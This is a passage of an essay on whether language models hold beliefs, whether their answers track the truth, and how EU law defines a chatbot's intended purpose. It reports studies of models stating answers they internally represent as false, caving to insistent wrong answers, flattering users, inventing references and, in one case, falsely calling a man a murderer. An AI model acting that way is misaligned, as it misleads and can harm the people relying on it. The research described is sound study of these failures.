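Typos are weaker evidence against belief than they seem, because the model may not be able to work out what a badly garbled sentence claims. A person who can't read a scrawled note about Paris may still know where Paris is. Translation is more troubling because it reduced the separation between true and false more than expected, given that the translated statements were no less predictable to the model. Mistakes by the translation program may explain some of this drop. If the rest is real, what the model represents depends partly on English sentences and not just on the facts they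 describe, so it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of coherence.

### How stable the beliefs are

A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure this fragility using two ideas from philosophy. According to the Lockean thesis, believing something means giving it a high enough probability. Hannes Leitgeb adds that the probability must stay high enough given anything else that one doesn't reject. The stability of a belief P is then

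stability(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

where x runs through the other statements that the model doesn't reject and t is the threshold for belief. To estimate Pr(P | x), Dies and colleagues ran the model on sentences of the form "Given x, P" and applied the three-way probe. If a model doesn't reject 1,000 other statements, and a belief stays above the threshold given 880 of them, its stability is 0.88. This was the typical average for beliefs about cities across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For medicines it was 0.71 and for word meanings 0.74.

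Under Leitgeb's condition, a single failure disqualifies a belief, so a candidate with a stability of 0.88 would not count as one. But some of the failures may not concern belief, because most of the statements x have no bearing on P. If "Given that Surat is in India" lowers a model's support for Oslo being in Norway, the model is probably not weighing evidence. The longer, odder sentence may have disturbed the representation, as one would expect from Haller and colleagues' results.

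Dies and colleagues also checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar support but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge each answer three times. The model's confidence in its first answer changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, and it was clearly above zero in just 11 combinations. In one combination, confidence clearly changed more for the more stable beliefs. A highly stable belief can also be false, since a model can keep giving the same wrong answer when challenged repeatedly.

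### Playing a part

A model that plays Aristotle will state that the Sun goes round the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether the model also represents such statements as true. Their characters were ten historical figures and five typical people of some period. For each character, they prepared 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled a truth probe so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1.

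Some models received only instructions or a few biographical facts. Others were trained on 300 answers in character, or went through Open Character Training, a longer process in which a model also learns to describe itself as the character. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice.

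They also tested behaviour. In one test, the model had already made a false claim and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, the model had to answer a question whose answer depended on the claim. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
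| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

Instructions alone made the model give the character's name and birthplace every time, but they hardly changed what it represented as true. Training on 300 answers changed that only slightly more. The trained models stood by 64.9% of the statements that were true both in the character's day and now, but only 14.2% of the character's errors. They often withdrew an error while staying in character.

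After training on the 300 answers, the characters' errors scored 0.43 on the probe, but the training had added only about 0.05. The errors must therefore have started well above the average falsehood, perhaps because a claim that educated people once believed sounds plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track plausibility or coherence. The behavioural tests strengthen their case, because the models defended about 7% of the claims that scored low on the probe for that character and 27% of those that scored high.

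If the probe is roughly right, a chatbot's words can be a performance in a fairly literal sense, because the model produces them while representing them as false. But Tom's lie and an actor's line both go against what the speaker believes. They differ because Tom's teacher expects an honest answer and the actor's audience doesn't. A probe can't measure what a chatbot's user had reason to expect, and one has to know that too before calling the chatbot's falsehood a lie.

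#### When the representation changes too

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that what a model represents as true can change with the role it is playing. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a prewritten conversation in which an AI praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god, as though Gemma had produced the AI's side. By the end, false answers to questions about chakras scored as more factual in Gemma's representations than true ones, and its accuracy on those questions had fallen from 77.8% to zero. On general science questions, its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, and the representations barely changed.

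When Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and it should answer every question wrongly, an ordinary truth probe's classifications reversed, even on basic science. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. They therefore included opposite-day examples when training the probe they used for the chakra conversation, but its classifications still reversed there.

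In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. The representations changed much less after a science-fiction story presented as fiction. Lampinen and colleagues take this to mean that the model was playing roles, not repeatedly changing its beliefs.

This makes sincerity harder to detect. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, a performance shows up as a mismatch between the model's words and what it represents as true, but in the chakra conversation the two match, although the model may be performing there as well. The experiments differ in their models, the length of the conversation, the claims involved and where those claims appeared. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own "yes" or "no". The placement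 of the claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's reply. Somebody would have to run both tests on the same model and claims to find out why the results differ.

### Judging speakers and being one

If assertion expresses belief, speakers should assert only what they believe. The 12 models that Zheng and colleagues tested mostly recognised the absurdity of "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The study also tested which rule for assertion the models applied when predicting what a speaker would say. For each of 12 situations that a speaker named Robin might be in, a model rated how likely she was to say p, deny p, say that she didn't know, or say "p, but I don't believe that".

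Two possible rules for assertion conflict when someone doesn't believe what her evidence supports. Suppose Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. She may say that it is unsafe if she should assert only what she believes, but if she should assert only what her evidence justifies, she may say that it is safe and could sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. Nearly all the models predicted that she would say the skywalk was unsafe. Across all the situations, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models' answers fit the belief rule better, while the K2 models' answers fit both rules equally well when they reasoned before answering.

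Zheng and colleagues then reversed the task. They told the models that Robin had said "p, but I don't believe that" and asked which situations she might be in. A model that applied its own rule would choose only the situations in which it had expected her to say this. But when the models reasoned first, they accepted situations they had previously ruled out, at average rates of 27% to 58% depending on the model family. The models seem to predict what speakers will say using a rule that they don't use to interpret what a speaker has said.

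None of this shows that the models follow the rule themselves. A habitual liar can still judge other people's honesty well. To obey the belief rule, a model would have to base its claims on its own beliefs, and Robin's situation has nothing to do with those. The relevant evidence comes from comparing a model's answers with its internal states. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. If the encoded answer counts as a belief, a model that states the wrong one as fact breaks the rule, and it could truthfully add "but I don't believe that", as in Moore's sentence.

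A model's stated confidence isn't a safe guide either. *Not One Belief* also describes a study by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The models' token probabilities, once calibrated, did track correctness.

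### Which theories of belief the evidence would satisfy

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, so the same results satisfy some of them and not others.

| What belief requires | Who holds or inspired this view | How the evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently giving the same answer when asked | Schwitzgebel, for language models | Plain answers about well-known facts meet it; a lightly trained character's errors usually don't survive a challenge |
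| Being a system whose behaviour is best predicted by attributing beliefs | Dennett | Defending a claim and reasoning from it count in favour, so Open Character Training could produce beliefs |
| Having mostly true beliefs that fit together | Davidson, Lewis | High accuracy on simple statements counts in favour, and sensitivity to wording counts against |
| An internal state with content and the right causal role | Fodor | Altering a truth direction changes the output, but only simple statements have been tested |
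| A probability that stays high given whatever else one doesn't reject | Leitgeb | Many of the beliefs that a probe finds would fail |

Schwitzgebel's standard, which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts in a similar form, requires no probes because it concerns only what the model outputs "when directly asked about P". Cappelen and Dever wouldn't need probes either, since they infer knowledge from correct answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept every result here and still deny that the numbers inside a model amount to beliefs about cities or the aether. Mallory could treat a model's "belief" as part of the make-believe.

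Frank Ramsey, whose work underlies the use of bets to measure belief, would have looked at what the model does. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein set this approach aside, partly because language models had few ways of acting. Agents now choose tools and carry out long tasks, so their choices can provide evidence that their words don't. If an agent playing Aristotle had to point a telescope at Mars, one could see whether it calculated the planet's position with the Earth or the Sun at the centre.

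## Whether an answer would change if the facts did

A model can keep representing and stating a claim as true long after it has become false. Truth probes can't detect this because they examine only the model. Testing whether an answer depends on the facts means asking what the system would have output if the facts had been different.

### Sensitivity and safety

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, which is abridged from a book of 1981, splits truth-tracking in the strict sense into two conditions. Applied to what a system says, they are:

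- Sensitivity: if p were false, the system would not say p.
- Adherence: if p were true, the system would say p.

Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, explain that Nozick used "sensitivity" for both conditions together, but philosophers now use it for just one, that if p were false, the person wouldn't believe p. This condition concerns only the situations where p is false that are otherwise most like the actual one. A woman who sees a tree in her garden meets the condition, because if nobody had planted the tree, she wouldn't think it was there. A mad scientist could make her seem to see a tree by stimulating her brain, but that possibility is too remote to matter.

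Adherence matters even when p is true and the system has said so. Nozick uses an example from Gilbert Harman to show this. Someone kills a dictator, and the newspapers report the death but then falsely deny it. Everyone who reads the denial believes it or no longer knows what to think. One man misses it and goes on believing the truth. He would have believed the denial too if he had seen it, so Nozick says he doesn't know that the dictator is dead.

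According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists now deny that knowledge requires sensitivity. One reason is that, under this requirement, George can know that he has hands but not that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. Ernest Sosa proposed safety instead, which requires p to be true in all nearby situations in which the person believes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives a simpler version, that the person could not easily have believed p falsely.

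### One model and three questions

Suppose a model finished training in January and has no access to search. In June, someone asks it for the capital of Australia, the mayor of a small town, and an article about medieval road tolls.

When asked for the capital of Australia, the model outputs "Canberra." This answer is safe, meaning it could not easily have been wrong, because capitals seldom move. Whether it is sensitive depends on how the facts might have differed. If Australia had chosen another site over a century ago, the training texts would have named that site, and so would the model. But if the government had moved the capital last month, the model would still output "Canberra."

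Asked who the mayor is, the model names Reed, who lost an election in May. The answer is false, so it doesn't track the truth. If Reed had won, the answer would be true but not sensitive, because the model would have named Reed however people voted. It would also be unsafe if Reed had won by only 12 votes. If Reed had won by a landslide, it would be safe even though the model had no information about the election, but the user would be relying on local politics being stable.

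For the article, the model invents an author, a title and a year. Suppose that by coincidence somebody wrote exactly this article. The reference is not sensitive, since the model would have produced it even if the article didn't exist. But it might count as safe on Sosa's definition, because the article may exist in every nearby situation. Timothy Williamson's and Duncan Pritchard's versions of safety avoid this result by also counting other false beliefs that the same method could easily have produced. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Pat draws a card from a hat, reads that oranges are fruits and believes it. The next card says that America is a province of Australia, and Pat believes that too. Similarly, a slightly different random choice of tokens would have given the user a reference to an article that doesn't exist.

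Arithmetic needs this broader kind of safety too. 17 × 24 is 408 in every possible situation, so we can't ask what the model would have said if the product were different. Instead, we can ask whether the same method would have given wrong answers for other numbers.

### The same method and the same prompt

Nozick also discusses a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would lie to her and she would still believe he was well. Yet she knows he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore keeps her method, looking at him, fixed when asking whether her belief would change. If he were ill and she were looking at him, she would not believe he was well.

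It is hard to say which method to keep fixed for a model. If the method is running these weights, even the Canberra answer isn't sensitive, because the weights stay the same whatever happens in Australia. If the method includes training, the answer is sensitive to anything that happened early enough to affect the training text.

One can also describe a method broadly, as answering factual questions, or narrowly, as naming national capitals. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. For example, a person who walks backwards while looking at a pencil on a desk eventually sees only a blur. Looking stops being a reliable way to tell that it is a pencil, but there is no obvious place where one method ends and another begins. The same difficulty arises when a user asks a model about national capitals, then county towns, then medieval villages.

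An answer can also depend on the wording of the prompt and the earlier conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took questions that small models had answered correctly in two different wordings, then insisted on a particular wrong answer in up to four messages. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the wrong answer for 300 of 313 questions, and Qwen 3.5 9B for 159 of 287. In a follow-up, they returned to 46 conversations in which Llama had accepted the wrong answer and asked the question again. Llama answered correctly 16 times with the whole conversation in its context, and 42 times when they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral reply. They found no such reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the follow-up. Larger chatbots may be much harder to mislead.

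If the prompt includes the whole conversation, Llama received two different prompts and its answers don't conflict. If the prompt is only the final question, Llama could easily have answered it wrongly. The second reading is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, because she might mention a wrong date without realising that this affects the reply.

Even so, she may learn something when the answer is right. Juan Comesaña imagines a party where Judy gives guests correct directions but has orders to mislead Michael. One guest nearly came in a realistic Michael costume. Comesaña thinks this guest knows where the party is, although Judy could easily have misled him, and concludes that knowledge doesn't require safety. A user who nearly typed the wrong date before getting the right one from Llama is in much the same position.

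### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds assesses the model together with its prompt, records, tools, checkers and any human reviewers, and calls this unit an "arrangement". In Reynolds's loose sense, an arrangement tracks the truth to the degree that it supports whole classes of answers. That support doesn't settle whether any particular answer would have changed if the facts had.

An answer is "answerable" to the facts, in Reynolds's terms, to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws. This influence can come from past corrections by surveyors, editors and teachers, which shaped the training text, or from a live route such as a search. These sources correspond to the two ways of describing the model's method. Past corrections make an answer depend on the facts only if we let the training vary with the facts, while a live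 route can do so even with the weights fixed.

Writers also revise text for reasons that have little to do with the facts. Propagandists revise their work to suit the party line or to persuade more readers, and a model trained on it inherits the effects of those revisions. Reynolds similarly describes a flattering chatbot as accurately tracking the wrong thing, the user's approval. Training on checkable answers is less prone to this problem, but the checking stops when training does, so a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't detect that a price has changed.

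A live route is not enough for what Reynolds calls corrective control. That requires all of the following, at least to some degree:

1. Changes in the relevant facts reach the arrangement.
2. The arrangement can detect a mismatch by comparing its answer with some standard.
3. The check does not simply repeat the original mistake.
4. The mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing.
5. The arrangement can improve the answer in time.

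Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly raises an alarm when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the alarm, the arrangement meets every requirement except the last.

### What search and code should fix

Suppose a courier asks a chatbot how much 37 crossings of a toll bridge will cost her this month, and whether her loaded van is under the bridge's weight limit. The toll was £4.00 when the model's training ended and is now £4.60. Each crossing after the twentieth in a month costs 15% less.

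A model without search will probably use the old toll. If it makes no other mistake, it will calculate 20 × £4.00 + 17 × £3.40 = £137.80. With search, it can find the current price list and get 20 × £4.60 + 17 × £3.91 = £158.47, but it may still make an arithmetic mistake.

With code and no search, the model can write a program that does the sum correctly every time and still gives £137.80. It can also test the program. Suppose the first version wrongly applies the discount to every crossing once there are more than 20. At the old toll, 21 crossings should cost £83.40, but the program returns £71.40. The model can use the failed test to see what to fix. But the program would have passed if the model had based both the program and the test on the same misunderstanding of the discount. A worked example from the bridge company would be a more independent test, though the model would need search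 to find one.

Neither addition helps with the van. Its weight isn't on any web page, so somebody has to drive it onto a weighbridge.

| Mistake | Should search fix it? | Should running and testing code fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using last year's toll | Yes, if it finds the current price list | No |
| Slipping in the arithmetic | No | Yes |
| Misunderstanding the discount | If it finds a clear explanation | Only if the test doesn't share the misunderstanding |
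| Using a wrong toll that every website has copied | No | No |
| Guessing the van's weight | No | No |

Reynolds proposes to test such predictions with medical questions. Doctors can answer some of these questions from published guidelines, while others require them to take a new measurement of the patient. Search should help mainly with the guideline questions, and a measuring instrument with the others. If search alone helped equally with both, that would be evidence against the theory.

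Reynolds admits that a simpler theory, on which additions help by supplying relevant information, predicts the same result. A harder test would compare two checkers that have the same information and are equally accurate, but differ in how often they share the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and each checker misjudges 10 of the 100. A checker that accepts 8 of the wrong answers catches the other 2 and raises 2 false alarms. A checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's would typically catch 9 and raise 9 false alarms. The independent checker finds many more errors, but it is useful only if the system can investigate alarms without making correct answers wrong. Reynolds reports no results from real systems for either test.

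### Evidence from systems that use records

Finding the new toll helps only if the model uses it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested something close to this by giving models structured data to put into words. It compared factual, fictional and counterfactual versions of 912 items. Changing an item to contradict the facts lowered the text's faithfulness to the data by only about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. Another AI model gave the scores, and it was more generous than human raters, especially to the factual items, so the real difference may be even smaller.

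This suggests that a model can write "£4.60" even if its training text said "£4.00". But it would presumably also write "£6.40" if the price list contained that typing error, so its answer depends on the toll only as far as the price list does.

Search can also return the wrong record. Reynolds describes three ways this happens. An outdated index may return last year's price list, a system that splits pages into pieces may return the toll without the discount, and a search that matches wording may return the toll for a different bridge. The Google overview in the Munich case cited a page that didn't mention the publishers.

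*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models answered accurately and confidently when given evidence that fitted the question, and with low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. Low confidence could therefore be a sign that a system has retrieved information about the wrong bridge. A model is less likely to have low confidence when given an old price list for the right bridge, because the list looks just like good evidence.

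People may also publish false pages to deceive readers. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The testers asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. So access to the web doesn't by itself determine how well a system handles false pages. The test doesn't show whether the chatbots did better because they checked their sources, because of what they had learned in training, or for some other reason.

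A published correction doesn't always help either. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after publishing articles about them. The systems may not have found the articles, or may have found them and not used them. Better search would help only with the first problem. Search products also make cruder errors, such as the one reported in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

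Harman's dictator example shows that search can make an answer worse. A model trained on the first newspaper reports would correctly answer that the dictator was dead. With search, it would retrieve many denials and might change its answer. Twenty newspapers repeating one official lie are not independent sources, so counting pages would only make the system more confident in the false answer.

None of these tests involved code, but Reynolds discusses a checker already used in a coding agent from Anthropic. A separate program examines each action the agent proposes and blocks those it classifies as destructive, so its warnings do have an effect. But it checks whether actions are safe, not whether statements are true. Anthropic also gave the checker more information about the agent's surroundings, but nobody measured whether this made its mistakes less like the agent's.

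### People rely on testimony too

Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have only read it or been told. If depending on other people's corrections means that a model's answer doesn't track the truth, then much of what people know about history and geography doesn't track it either.

The objection is right about answers like "Canberra". Becker and Black describe Sandy Goldberg's proposal that the method of someone who learns from testimony includes the speaker and how she formed her belief. A hearer can then benefit from checks that only the speaker made, and a model could presumably benefit in the same way from the people who wrote its training text. John Greco argues that we use the concept of knowledge largely to identify good informants, and that good informants need safe beliefs rather than sensitive ones. By that standard, a model without search can be a good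 informant about capitals, but not about mayors.

However, people often remember who told them something. A woman who learned the mayor's name from her neighbour can reconsider if the neighbour turns out to be unreliable. Reynolds expects training to preserve the general patterns of a body of writing better than details such as who said what and where. This would explain why a model can write sensibly about medieval tolls and still invent the references. If so, search should help with references in particular.

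People can also check testimony in other ways. The woman can go to the town hall, and if she relies on an old timetable, she will miss her train. But a historian can't visit ancient Rome. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a man called Izzy who has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Reynolds accepts that Izzy's words may refer to real things, but only what appears on the screen can correct him. Izzy is human, but his position is close to that of a chatbot whose only tool is search.

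Corrections also last longer and spread further among people than among chatbots. If an attendant tells the courier that the toll is now £4.60, she will probably remember it next week and may tell other drivers. If she corrects a chatbot that has no memory or search, it will go back to £4.00 in its next conversation. A chatbot with memory but no search may remember her correction, but it will still give other drivers the old toll unless the developer shares the correction between users.

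## What "intended purpose" means and who decides it

A courier who asks a chatbot for a bridge toll assumes it is meant to answer questions like hers, but the company may state in its terms that nobody should rely on its answers. If the chatbot gives her the wrong toll, whether it malfunctioned or she misused it depends on what it is for. People who disagree about that are often using "purpose" in different senses.

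### Four senses of "purpose"

Suppose a company advertises a general chatbot as an assistant for everyday life. A man asks it whether he can eat cooked rice left on the counter overnight, and it answers that the rice will be fine if he reheats it thoroughly. That is wrong, because bacteria in the rice can produce a toxin that survives reheating.

People sometimes use "purpose" to mean the training objective, such as predicting text or winning raters' approval. The rice answer may have served both well. Many people believe that reheating makes food safe, so such a sentence is likely to appear in text, and a rater who shared the belief would have approved of it.

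A system can also acquire a function because training or the market kept whatever worked. Bubble Wrap began in 1957 as textured wallpaper, but factories still make it because it protects parcels well. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's history-based view of functions, its function is now to protect parcels. If people keep returning to a chatbot because its answers are usually right, then one of its functions is to inform them, and the rice answer is a failure. But if a chatbot stays in use because lonely people enjoy talking to it, its function is to keep them company, and it could do that while being wrong about rice. A general chatbot probably has several such functions, and usage figures alone don't show which ones explain its success.

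The declared purpose is whatever the provider says the system is for. If the provider calls it "an assistant for everyday life", that seems to cover a question about leftover rice. If the terms of use also say that nobody should rely on the answers, the provider has made two declarations, and somebody has to decide how to interpret them together.

A system's design, its advertising and the habits of its likely users also invite certain uses. This chatbot lets anyone type any question, and it replies in complete sentences without hedging. Someone with a bowl of rice will predictably ask it about the rice, even if nobody at the company considered that use.

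| Sense of "purpose" | What settles it | How the rice answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The quantity that developers chose to optimise | Possibly a success |
| Acquired function | Why training and customers kept this system or its predecessors | A failure, if they kept it for being informative |
| Declared purpose | What the provider says in instructions, documentation, terms and advertising | A failure by the advertising, but perhaps not by the terms |
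| Invited use | The design, the advertising and what users will foreseeably do | A failure |

Someone who says that a chatbot only predicts text is describing its training objective, and only the pretraining part of it. This doesn't settle its intended purpose in the other senses, just as a taxi driver's pay doesn't settle what taxis are for. Drivers earn more for longer trips, but taxis are for taking people where they want to go. The pay helps explain why some drivers take needlessly long routes, though passengers still have grounds for complaint, and a training objective can similarly help explain a chatbot's mistakes. For the same reason, the bullshit argument doesn't settle a chatbot's intended purpose in the other senses.

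The senses also differ in who decides the purpose. Developers choose the training objective, and the provider alone chooses what purpose to declare. Nobody simply decides on an acquired function, since it depends on what customers happened to value. The provider and its users together produce the invited use.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a provider's duties depend largely on what its system is for. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk, so its provider must manage its risks and make it suitably accurate. Point 12 of *Article 3* defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements".

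The provider therefore decides the intended purpose, but it has to do so publicly. A company can't advertise a tool as an expert on employment law and then, after a complaint, say that it had privately intended the tool for creative writing. But the definition has no rule for cases where the advertisement and the instructions conflict. A regulator could read the instructions as narrowing the advertisement, or treat the advertisement as evidence that the company didn't mean the instructions seriously.

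Point 13 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, if a firm buys software for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs, a manager may well use the same scores to decide which existing workers to dismiss. The provider of a high-risk system has to consider such misuse when it assesses risks, and the instructions have to cover the resulting risks.

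Both definitions suit a product with a single use. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, writes that the idea is typical of product safety law but "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems. A general chatbot can rank job applicants if someone pastes in their CVs, though its provider may have neither suggested this use nor ruled it out. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, thinks providers could argue that they did not design the system for that purpose, which is different from failing to prevent it. The trade publication CEE Legal Matters reports that a provider could not make this argument if its documentation mentioned the high-risk use.

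Providers therefore have a reason to exclude uses in writing, and Bertuzzi reports that some already exclude high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. If an employer uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer may be the one who decides its purpose and takes on the provider's duties, because the Act transfers those duties to anyone who changes a general system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

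Misuse is just as hard to pin down, because the Act defines it by contrast with the intended purpose. The more narrowly a provider declares that purpose, the more of its customers' uses count as misuse. Asking about rice would be a proper use of "an assistant for everyday life" and a misuse of "a tool for creative writing", even if the two chatbots ran on the same model and looked the same on screen. Whether his question counted as misuse would make little difference to the man with the rice, since the Act's accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems, and kitchen advice isn't listed as high-risk.

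The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists what applies from December 2026:

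| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties that the EU did not postpone, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems embedded in products |

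The amendments to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act changed other definitions, such as "safety component", but not those of "intended purpose" and "foreseeable misuse". The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Regulators will therefore have some guidance before they have to apply the definition of "intended purpose" to a chatbot, but for now what it means for general systems is largely a matter of lawyers' opinions.

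### Accuracy in data protection law

Data protection law concerns information about identifiable people, so it doesn't cover advice about rice. The accuracy principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". For example, a hospital may need a patient's exact date of birth, whereas a cinema may need to know only that a customer is over 18.

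This wording offers a chatbot's provider a possible defence. If the provider processes personal data only to train a language model, it is unclear what purpose a false answer would be too inaccurate to serve. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* in 2024. According to a summary by the law firm William Fry, the report accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train the model and not to provide accurate information.

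The taskforce did not treat this as an excuse. It warned that users are likely to take the outputs as factually accurate, including those about individuals (The Express Tribune, *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*). It wanted OpenAI to make clear to users that the text "may be biased or made up" (ITPro, *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*), but found that such measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024). These views were preliminary, and the national investigations were still going on.

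The taskforce's remark about purpose treats two activities as one. OpenAI uses text about people to train a model, and ChatGPT later produces text about a person because somebody has asked. Training may be the purpose of using the original text, but it poorly explains why ChatGPT answers a question about someone. Saying that the answer needn't be accurate because the data were for training makes the same mistake as saying that a chatbot only predicts text.

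The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, avoided this mistake in a 2024 consultation on generative AI. In its view, how accurate a model must be depends on what people will use it for. A tool that helps game designers invent storylines may not need accurate outputs, but one that summarises customers' complaints does. Accuracy matters more as users rely on a model for information instead of inspiration. This standard is close to the invited use, and it is easy to apply to a tool with one job. A general chatbot supplies both information and inspiration through the same text box, so the standard would have to vary with the request and be stricter for "Who is the mayor?" than for "Write a ghost story about a mayor".

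#### Where noyb's complaints stand

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has tried to get regulators to enforce the accuracy principle. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had said it could block information about him but could not correct the date.

noyb's complaint of March 2025 concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT answered that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and that he had tried to murder a third. None of this had happened. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb took the case to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian regulator.

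Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision. The Austrian regulator passed the first one to its Irish counterpart in September 2024, after OpenAI had made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (March 2026) found that European regulators had issued only one final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, an Italian fine of €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine that month, without immediately publishing its reasons. The fine mainly concerned failings other than inaccuracy, such as the lack of a legal basis for training, so even an appeal might not show how accurate a chatbot has to be.

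The law may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the EU was still negotiating amendments to the GDPR after amending the AI Act.

### Product liability and the leftover rice

The man with the rice may have a better claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer has to pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

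A court deciding what people are entitled to expect of a product has to consider how the manufacturer presents it, including its labelling and instructions, and its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introductory recitals extend foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. They add that a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer also cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. Of the four senses of purpose, the directive therefore relies most on the invited use. A line in the terms of use might affect what people are entitled to expect, but it would be one circumstance among several.

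The directive covers only some kinds of harm, chiefly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Food poisoning is covered, but a courier who budgets for the wrong toll cannot claim, because the loss is only financial. Holmen could not claim for damage to his reputation, though medically recognised psychological harm would be covered.

Even the food-poisoning claim faces an obstacle, because under the recitals information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was unrelated to the printed paper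 itself.

A chatbot's provider could compare the rice answer to the horseradish tip. The comparison is doubtful because the newspaper would have been the same physical product whatever advice it printed, whereas a chatbot's answers depend on how its software works. If a chatbot often gives dangerous advice about food, that looks like a fault in the product. No court has yet had the chance to decide this under the new directive.

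### What providers promise and what they disclaim

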